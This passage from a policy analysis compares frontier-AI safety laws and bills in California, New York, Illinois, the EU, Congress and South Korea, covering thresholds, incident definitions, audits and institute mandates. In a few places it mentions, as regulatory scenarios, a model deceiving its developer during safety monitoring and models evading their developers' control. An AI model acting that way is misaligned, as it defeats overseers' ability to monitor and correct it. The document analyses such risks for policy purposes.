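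The bill that passed was still stricter than SB 53. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047 would have allowed for a model costing $100 million.

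### The governor's rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass a second bill changing it, an arrangement called a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState describes reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, before she and Bores compromised. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

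Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on California's law.

The new text is wider in three ways. The casualty threshold fell from at least 100 people to more than 50, and a model "evading the control" of its developer or user became a separate category. The law also dropped the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million to train. A developer that trains one for $60 million now has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, whereas the 2025 text would not have covered that developer.

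Most other changes made the law narrower. The 2025 text covered any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while the new one lists murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks. The harm must arise from a single incident, and California's exclusions apply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the fuller duties now depend on whether a developer has more than $500 million in revenue, not on how much it spends on computation.

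The 2025 text had also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation can preserve much of a large model's ability with far less computation, so removing this category excludes some of the small but capable models that worried Newsom in 2024.

The most important provision dropped was the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. Large developers now have to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then comply with it. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon, releasing one would violate the law. But each company writes its own framework, so it can largely decide how much the law restricts it.

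New York kept some provisions that are stricter than California's. Developers have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new office funded by large developers can require additional reports without the legislature's approval. The sponsors therefore got something in return for their concessions, though the maximum fines are a tenth of those the legislature originally passed.

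### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois created its law by amending an existing bill. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* shows that a senator introduced SB 315 in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", a typical label for a placeholder. In May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced everything after the enacting clause. Comparing the amendment with the introduced bill would show only that every duty was new, so California's law is a more informative baseline.

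The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does, with the same thresholds, harms and three exclusions. Edly-Allen's amendment had also said that the original developer of a model was not the responsible "frontier developer" of a version that an unaffiliated company modified. California business groups had sought a similar provision in 2025. The text the Senate passed two days after the amendment omitted Edly-Allen's provision, which leaves responsibility for modified models less clear.

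Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the main way the law goes beyond those of the other two states. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

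The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and describes any material deviations. The audit could reveal that a company promised tests and didn't run them. It would be less useful against a company that promises very little, because the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

According to the Daily Herald, later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, an advocacy group called Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments specified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a more detailed schedule, in which the ownership disclosures and whistleblower protections begin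 in 2027 and the frameworks and audits in 2028.

Illinois may have kept its audits partly because the industry was divided. According to the NYU center, legislators faced fierce lobbying from the technology industry, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. California's law had also been in force since January 2026, and large developers faced nearly identical rules in New York from 2027. An Illinois law with the same definitions therefore added less work than it would have a year earlier.

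### The thresholds side by side

The three enacted laws share one definition of catastrophic risk, so the last row covers all of them.

| Text | Casualties or damage | Covered harms | Covered developers | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crimes, and harms of comparable severity | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million per model, plus some fine-tuned models | Public information, and other software the model did not help |
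| RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | Weapons and autonomous crimes | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | University research |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | Weapons, cyberattacks (including help with them), serious crimes, and evading control | Over 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Current laws in California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and four other crimes, and evading control | Over 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Public information, lawful federal activity, and other software the model did not help; university research in New York |

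These texts mostly support the prediction that duties lose coverage. In California and New York, legislators added exemptions, cut fines and removed audit requirements after the first full version of each bill. But New York and Illinois both copied California's definition, so the three states are not independent tests of the prediction. Duties that shrink within each legislature can apparently still grow from one state to the next, since the states that acted later required faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations, and Illinois then added audits.

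None of the three states added discrimination or emotional wellbeing to its definition of catastrophic risk, so the changes do not support the hypothesis that definitions drift from catastrophe toward everyday harms. New York covered companion chatbots in a separate law, so people who wanted rules for them did not need to add them to the RAISE Act.

Some of the narrowing, however, weakened the laws against the disasters they were supposed to prevent. Legislators removed human-directed cyberattacks and most thefts of model weights from the laws' scope, and they deleted New York's deployment ban. The exclusion for share prices did not hinder work on catastrophic risk.

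### Federal standards and a proposed ban

California and New York may let developers meet their state incident-reporting duties by following a future federal rule, if that rule addresses catastrophic risk and is at least roughly as strict. Illinois lets a federal standard replace more of its law, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. A federal reporting rule about biased or unreliable AI would not qualify in any of the three states, so developers would have to follow both the federal and state rules.

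The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The state laws are instead based on a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill has not become law. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalize today's AI. A list of traits is more vulnerable to this criticism than a damage threshold, because an ordinary product can have a listed trait without endangering anyone. Also in November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

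### How "systemic risk" entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, such as hiring or policing. It had no rules for general-purpose models and did not define "systemic risk". After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament proposed in June 2023 that developers of all "foundation models" should reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

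In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act and proposed self-regulation. In December, negotiators agreed on two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models would have some documentation duties, but only those whose models posed systemic risk would have to test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The agreement still covered a wide range of harms, but its safety duties applied to far fewer developers than Parliament had proposed.

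The final Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Widespread discrimination could qualify, though it falls outside the American states' definition.

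The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the European safety duties but none of the state ones. Newsom's experts pointed out that European regulators can also consider other criteria, such as a model's capabilities or whether it has 10,000 registered business users. The EU can thus extend its safety duties to a model below the threshold without amending the Act, whereas California's legislature has to change its definition.

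Officials and outside experts narrowed the term again in practice, without any change to the Act's wording, by writing a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply. The code's first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, of July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but discrimination is no longer on the mandatory list.

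### Why "serious incident" fits frontier models badly

The 2021 proposal defined a serious incident as one that led to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or that "might have led or might lead" to such harm. The final Act removed the quoted words, so near misses no longer count. It also added violations of fundamental-rights law to the definition, though the proposal had already required developers to report those separately.

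This definition was reasonable for the high-risk systems the Commission had in mind. If hospital software sends a patient home by mistake and the patient dies, there is an identifiable product, failure and victim. Negotiators later used the same definition for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Critics can object that it misses important events and includes too many unimportant ones.

The definition does not cover dangers that have not yet caused death or property damage, such as a model that deceives its developer during safety monitoring or a thief who has just copied the model's weights. The definition also refers to an AI *system*, meaning a product that people use, while the duty falls on the developer of the underlying *model*. A developer may discover the deception months before it puts the model into any product.

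The definition can also include far too much, because it covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". Suppose a small company uses a general-purpose model to build a hiring tool that illegally rejects older applicants. That may be a serious incident, but the model's developer might never hear of it and could do little about it. A developer with millions of users could spend its time investigating many such cases while a more dangerous event went unreported.

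Still, the European definition has one clear advantage over California's category for the materialization of a catastrophic risk, because a single death can meet it. Regulators may learn more from a series of small accidents than from waiting for one that hurts more than 50 people. The voluntary code also addresses part of the omission by requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

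## Successive bill texts on government AI safety institutes and research

A law that creates a government institute to work on AI safety is a benefit provision, so the models predict that legislators will keep adding purposes to it. Since 2024, members of Congress have tried to write a statutory mandate for the institute that is now CAISI. The lists of functions in their bills shrank in 2024 and grew in 2026, and the word "safety" mostly disappeared from them.

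### The Senate's AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 without a statute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In April 2024, senators from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) to give the institute a statutory basis. The Senate Commerce Committee later replaced the bill's whole text with a substitute.

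As introduced, the bill listed 20 functions for the institute. These included researching how to measure "system and model safety", helping agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm, writing guidelines to stop AI systems from violating privacy and other rights, and funding universities and others to develop better tests. The substitute listed seven functions and included none of these four. The institute's original mission also included helping federal agencies adopt AI and promoting innovation in the industry, but the substitute kept only the development of voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

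The committee also edited some of the functions it kept. It changed guidelines for "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI to best practices for "reliable and secure" development, deployment and use. It changed the purpose of blue-teaming, which means helping a system's owner find and fix its weaknesses, from addressing "risks and negative impacts" to addressing reliability. A model can be reliable and secure without being safe, for example if it gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent every time someone asks.

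Neither version defined safety. In the substitute, the word no longer appeared in the institute's mission or functions, only in its name.

One small edit, however, turned the closed list of functions into an open one. The functions "are as follows" in the first version and "include the following" in the substitute. The institute could perhaps have kept tracking incidents, but its director would have had trouble defending a large program on a subject the committee had just removed.

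Neither the 20 functions nor the seven mentioned mass casualties, weapons or loss of control. The introduced bill put most of the work on these risks in a section separate from the institute's, on a testbed program that NIST and the Department of Energy would run. The program had to prioritize scenarios that posed security risks, including autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and could use classified facilities to study them.

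The committee's changes fit poorly with the theory that legislators widen benefits to serve their districts, because the committee deleted university funding, the function with the most obvious local recipients.

### The House's Center for AI Advancement and Reliability

The House version was H.R. 9497, the U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The name of its proposed center left out "safety", but the bill's text used the word more than a dozen times, usually at the end of the phrase "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". It did not define the word either. The center could conduct research toward "common definitions" of AI safety, security and robustness, so whoever ran it would have had a large say in defining its subject.

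S. 4178 covered weapons threats in its testbed program, but the House bill did not mention weapons. Its closest references to catastrophic risk were requirements that the center support research on risks "across several timescales" and assess how people could use AI to endanger national or economic security. The phrase "across several timescales" looks like a compromise between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones, especially since the same sentence singles out "demonstrable safety risks".

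*How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?* (Tsalidis and Klein, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, compares the House bill with the Senate substitute clause by clause. Tsalidis and Klein slightly preferred the Senate's name, because similar bodies abroad were also called safety institutes, but they thought the House mission was broader and more focused on safety. They credited the Senate bill for listing specific work on deepfakes and on defending AI systems against attack, which the House bill did not. The Future of Life Institute works mainly on large-scale risks, so its preference for the broader mission suggests that advocates of catastrophic-risk work may sometimes prefer a vague mandate that includes safety to a precise one that leaves it out.

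*Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the committee approved H.R. 9497 with amendments on September 11, two days after its introduction. The Congressional Budget Office's December summary, listed in LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), still described a $10 million center with a consortium of outside groups to support it. Neither chamber's bill became law.

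### New names in London and Washington

Governments can also change an institute's remit without legislation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. No statute defined the institute's remit, so ministers only had to announce the change. They said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They added a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute kept its research on loss of control over AI systems.

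The institute had already been studying weapons and loss of control, and most fraud is not catastrophic, so this was a smaller shift toward catastrophic risk than the new name might suggest.

The United States followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's press release, described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". CDO Magazine likewise reported that the center would keep evaluating AI systems' capabilities and risks and developing best practices. Lutnick presented it as more of a break, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators would no longer face such limits.

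The Commerce Department described the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate both foreign and American AI systems. Earlier, in March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners. NIST had also asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", so the remit still included bias, but of a different kind.

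In June 2026 the White House ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models and to move that work into a classified process, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an unsigned tracker that relied mainly on a Wall Street Journal report. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that month. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) emphasizes the order's measures to strengthen government systems' cyber defenses.

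CAISI could still study the same risks under this order, but fewer people could use the results. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) that month cited the center's published research on significant security vulnerabilities and its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company choosing between models could have used that evaluation. Keeping some results secret is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one. But secrecy also stops outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good.

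### The 2026 bills

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, who had both sponsored S. 4178, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill uses the name CAISI and lists 17 functions. The first seven come almost unchanged from the 2024 substitute, and the other ten are new.

One new function is to examine safeguards against the "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This is an odd phrase, because a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon fully intends to. The drafters presumably meant uses that the developer did not intend. Four more of the new functions concern cybersecurity, evaluations by other agencies, and national standards. The remaining five are mostly about developing or using AI:

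- a list of occupations that need training for the spread of AI
- quality standards for scientific data used to train models
- weaknesses in the supply chain for chips and other hardware
- ways for the government to use AI against fraud
- techniques and metrics to promote AI development.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It gives CAISI 27 duties, including versions of all 17 functions in the Senate bill. The wording is often identical, but the House draft drops "unintended" from the clause on weapons, which fixes the problem with terrorists.

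The draft defines catastrophic risk but not safety. Its definition uses nearly the same words as California's law and the same thresholds. CAISI would license independent auditors, who would check whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. None of the earlier texts gave the institute a role like this. It would remain mainly a research and standards body, but it could refer companies to the attorney general.

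Some of the draft's wording suggests that its list of duties was assembled from several older texts. For example, the draft defines "foreign adversary" as a small group of countries that includes China and Russia, but the duties refer to a "foreign competitor", which the draft doesn't define. A French AI developer competes with American ones, so CAISI might have to evaluate its models too.

Obernolte also sponsored a shorter bill, H.R. 9363, which would change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft from two days before the bill's introduction, doesn't use the word "safety". It lists eight duties, mostly concerning risks to national and economic security. One is to arrange voluntary evaluations of advanced systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

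Obernolte then offered a replacement text, the U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* describes it as making "conforming and technical changes", but at least two of the changes were substantive. One removed the draft's requirement that the center publish the standards and best practices it helped develop. Both texts let the director choose whether to publish evaluations, so neither would reverse the White House's reported order.

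The substitute also changed which AI systems the center would evaluate. The draft had covered "frontier" systems, which the center would define. The substitute covers AI systems "with national or economic security implications", and the center has to work out the details with intelligence and cybersecurity officials. The new wording could help catastrophic-risk work, because a small model that specializes in designing viruses might not count as a frontier system but clearly has implications for national security. It could also cover much ordinary software, because almost any widely used product affects economic security in some way.

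The committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25, after accepting three amendments that added subjects to the center's work. The center would develop standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It would also study how to explain and interpret what AI systems do, and follow progress in autonomous AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI, a subject that bears directly on loss of control. Representative Valerie Foushee withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments, so the committee's additions all concerned how advanced systems work and what they can do. The withdrawal does not show that her colleagues opposed the idea.

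The table covers only the lists of functions, so it leaves out the testbed programs. The last row shows the substitute before the committee made its three additions.

| Text | Name of institute | Listed functions | Functions that name mass-casualty weapons or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4178, introduced in April 2024 | AI Safety Institute | 20 | 0 |
| S. 4178, committee substitute | AI Safety Institute | 7 | 0 |
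| H.R. 9497, introduced in September 2024 | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | 5 activities and 5 requirements | 0 |
| Young and Cantwell's 2026 bill | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 17 | 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 27 | 2 |
| H.R. 9363, June 2026 substitute | Center for AI Security and Innovation | 7 | 1 |

### Which changes count as widening

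Replacing one subject with another counts as two changes under the clause-by-clause test, a narrowing and a widening. All of the changes below affect benefits, and none is vertical, because none changes a threshold.

| Change | Classification |
|---|---|
| Senate committee drops safety measurement, incident tracking, rights guidelines and research funding, 2024 | Narrowing |
| Senate committee makes the list of functions open-ended, 2024 | Horizontal widening, though only potential |
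| Senate committee bars organizations controlled by China, Russia and certain other governments from using the institute's resources, 2024 | Narrowing of the recipients |
| British institute drops bias and adds criminal misuse, 2025 | Narrowing and horizontal widening |
| American institute drops "safety" from its name, 2025 | No change in scope |
| Commerce Department adds foreign AI systems and concentrates on demonstrable risks, 2025 | Horizontal widening and narrowing |
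| White House stops the publication of evaluations, 2026 | No change in scope |
| New Senate bill adds ten functions to the 2024 substitute, 2026 | Horizontal widening |
| H.R. 9363 replaces "frontier" systems with those that have security implications, 2026 | Horizontal widening of what the center evaluates |
| The same substitute limits work on security measures to those systems, where the draft had covered all AI, 2026 | Narrowing |
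| House committee adds agents, interpretability research and autonomous AI research, 2026 | Horizontal widening |

These bills give mixed support to the prediction that benefits widen on the way to enactment. S. 4178 lost most of its functions in committee, while H.R. 9363 gained several subjects. The clearest widening happened between the 2024 and 2026 Congresses, which resembles how the benefits of highway projects spread over successive renewals. The resemblance is loose because few of the new functions have an obvious local recipient.

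These texts show little sign of a drift from catastrophe toward discrimination or emotional wellbeing. Privacy and other rights were in the first Senate text and later disappeared, while weapons moved from the testbed program into the institute's own list of functions. The mandates did shift somewhat from safety to security, which suits some catastrophic risks better than others. Security plainly includes defending against terrorists and foreign spies, but the word fits less well when a model escapes its developer's control without any attacker involved. The 2026 texts cover that danger mainly through the House draft's definition of catastrophic risk and the amendment on autonomous research.

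The promotion of AI may be what has crowded the lists. Using AI to catch fraud is worthwhile, but it does not prevent harm from AI. Promotion was not a new purpose in 2026, since the original S. 4178 included innovation in the institute's mission. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, may not have regarded the 17-function bill as her main answer to catastrophic risk. She also released a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

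### Korea's definition of AI safety

Unlike any of these American texts, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the government promulgated in January 2025, defines AI safety. Article 12 defines it as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from risks related to AI and the "foundation of trust" in an AI society is maintained. The same article lets the science minister operate an AI Safety Research Institute.

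The first half of this is close to the safety engineer's definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. The second half is much wider because it covers damage to trust, which almost every serious complaint about AI seems to involve. If somebody floods an election campaign with AI-generated recordings of candidates, nobody is injured and no property is damaged, but voters stop believing genuine recordings as well, so this falls under Article 12. Biased lending software or a chatbot that often gets facts wrong could fall under it for the same reason.

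The institute's tasks include analyzing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The article does not rank these tasks or set aside a share of the work for catastrophic risk.

Article 32 of the same act is much narrower. It requires AI companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but only if the system's training used more computation than a threshold set by decree. The government chose 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the American state laws. Discrimination by a small company's hiring software is therefore within the institute's field of study, but the company has no duties under Article 32.

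The two articles fit the expectation that lawmakers define benefits broadly and duties narrowly. They also show that a law can define safety broadly and still impose narrow duties, provided the drafters limit those duties separately. Article 12 connects the two articles by making support for compliance with Article 32 one of the institute's tasks. The institute must therefore give some attention to the most computationally demanding systems, though no particular amount is guaranteed.

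### Whether a long list sets priorities

The number of functions in a bill is a very poor guide to what an institute will do. One of the 20 functions in the original S. 4178 was managing the institute's own work. The Great American AI Act's draft splits one of the Senate bill's functions into two and merges two others into one. Each change alters the count but not the work. Holding a meeting twice a year counts as one of the draft's 27 duties, as does licensing and supervising the auditors of every large frontier developer.

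Suppose CAISI had 100 employees and the 27 duties in that draft. Its director could assign 80 of them to weapons, cyberattacks and the audits, and 20 to everything else. The next director could reverse those numbers. Both could claim to comply with the law, because it requires them to carry out every duty but does not specify how much effort to give each one.

Other parts of a bill show more about its priorities. H.R. 9497 listed what its center's activities "may include", while the 2026 House bills list what the director "shall" do. H.R. 9363 also sets a 180-day deadline for defining which systems the center will cover, which forces the director to start on that task. The testbed sections of the two Senate bills come closest to ranking the work. Both use the word "prioritize" for security work that includes autonomous cyberattacks and weapons. As written, the bills therefore gave catastrophic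 misuse a higher priority in testbed work than its share of the institute's functions would suggest.

Sponsors sometimes indicate their priorities outside the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office mentions only some of CAISI's 27 duties, including security standards, evaluations, the detection of synthetic content and the licensing of auditors. It leaves out the list of occupations and the use of AI against fraud. A director might follow the priorities this suggests, but the summary has no legal force.

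A long list can still do harm, because every mandatory duty takes staff time and a small office has little to spare. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte told the House Science Committee that even the short list in H.R. 9363 was too much for the $20 million a year it authorized. He offered amendments to raise the figure to $100 million and to remove a cap on hiring technical experts, but withdrew both. The committee's chairman promised to revisit the funding before the bill went further. The markup therefore added three subjects to the center's work without adding money. Dilution is most likely under these conditions, though one of the added subjects, autonomous AI research, is itself catastrophic-risk work.

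## Counts of what legislatures label as AI safety

Frontier-model laws and bills about CAISI are a tiny part of American AI legislation. State legislators considered more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). Counting bills by subject can show how much of this legislation concerns catastrophic risk, but the answer depends heavily on what each count includes.

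### How many state AI laws there are

Counts of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 range from 20 to 159. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159, according to its director in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). That figure excludes another 37 laws on data centers. Goodwin cites a Stanford count of 150. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports a count of 136 from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the total at roughly 100.

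The count of 20 comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). The forum wanted to know which bills would create direct obligations for private companies, so it excluded changes to criminal law, election rules, school programs and laws solely about government use of AI. It included some bills that governors had not yet signed.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two frontier-model laws of 2025, make up 1.3 percent of the NYU total and 10 percent of the forum's. The NYU percentage is a better measure of how much state AI lawmaking concerns catastrophe, while the forum's is better for the regulation of AI companies specifically.

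Counts of introduced bills are less informative. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports fewer than 200 in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. But in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler found that roughly 40 percent of the "1,000+" bills people were citing did not really seem to be about AI. About 90 percent of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers, which would leave about 60 out of 1,000. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 bills a year mattered for frontier AI development.

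Both sides of the debate over federal preemption use these counts. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that states were taking fifty different approaches. Hayden and Adler, on the other side, had reason to emphasize how few bills regulate AI companies.

### What the state laws are about

Hayden's memo for the Institute for Family Studies sorts 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 through 2025. The table shows the categories most relevant to the dispute over safety. Hayden has no category for catastrophic risk and treats frontier-model laws as a kind of transparency law, so the last row counts only SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

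| Subject | Laws | Share of 276 |
|---|---|---|
| Government use, committees and task forces | 85 | 31% |
| Deepfakes of all kinds | 82 | 30% |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material (also counted under deepfakes) | 26 | 9% |
| Consumer protection of all kinds | 69 | 25% |
| Discrimination and high-risk decisions (also counted under consumer protection) | 24 | 9% |
| Chatbots (also counted under consumer protection) | 10 | 4% |
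| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 | Under 1% |

The memo's main categories add up to about 370 laws because a law can belong to more than one. The memo has no category for children, so the 26 laws on sexual abuse material are only a minimum count of child protection laws, which also appear among the laws on chatbots and schools.

Counts like this one can also leave out changes made to a law after enactment. Hayden's memo of April 2026 describes the RAISE Act as banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but New York had dropped that ban in March. The count also includes Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which legislators significantly scaled back in 2026. Babwah Brennen describes 2026 as the year of the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

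States enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, according to the NYU center, and 14 of them, or 13 percent, concerned companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. In 2025 the center had counted two companion-chatbot laws and two frontier-model laws. Illinois was the only state about to join California and New York in having a full frontier-model law. Connecticut adopted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers but none of the other duties in a full law.

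The increase from two to 14 may be slightly exaggerated, because the center's 2026 figure appears to include laws "similar" to companion-chatbot laws. Hayden found ten chatbot laws from 2023 through 2025, in a category that also covers mental health apps and simple disclosure rules. Still, the increase is too large to be mainly due to classification.

Federal policy gave state legislators a reason to choose child safety as a subject, or at least as a label. President Trump's December 2025 executive order threatened legal challenges to state AI laws but listed child safety among the subjects federal law should leave to the states. The administration later asked Congress not to preempt state protections for children, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Babwah Brennen thinks child safety would have attracted attention anyway,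 and lawsuits over teenagers' suicides had already made it urgent.

### Federal documents by risk

The best source for federal policy is AGORA, an archive of AI laws and other governance documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* says AGORA is meant to include every federal law and regulation on AI, proposed or enacted, since 2020. It leaves out general laws, such as the Civil Rights Act, that affect AI without mentioning it. Its staff collect state laws ad hoc, so shares calculated from its state data are unreliable.

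Researchers at MIT used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to code AGORA's documents for 24 kinds of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results for 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. The coding separates brief mentions of a risk from explicit measures against it, which typically take at least a paragraph.

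| Risk | Documents that address it at all | Documents with explicit measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 (6%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 (7%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 (1%) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 (9%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 (5%) |
| Overreliance, including emotional dependence | 82 (12%) | 24 (4%) |
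| Toxic content, including child sexual abuse material | 38 (6%) | 17 (2%) |

The top three rows are closest to catastrophic risk. One document can address all three of these risks, so the share of documents that address at least one could be anywhere from 18 to 40 percent, and the share with explicit measures against at least one could be from 7 to 14 percent. By this measure, federal documents address dangerous capabilities somewhat more than discrimination, and much more than toxic content.

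The real contrast with the states is smaller than it looks. A federal document counts if any part of it addresses a risk, whereas the state figures come from sorting whole laws by subject. AGORA's staff also divide large laws into separate documents, so the annual defense bill can contribute many entries. Of the 684 documents, 415 mention national security. The weapons category includes lethal autonomous weapons and ordinary malware, most of which would not meet the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

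The coding has problems too. One table in the study swaps the descriptions for its weapons and fraud headings, though this is probably only a printing error, since the headings and numbers match those in another table. Before choosing the model, the researchers compared its answers with those of human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to overestimate risk coverage in documents that use governance-related language.

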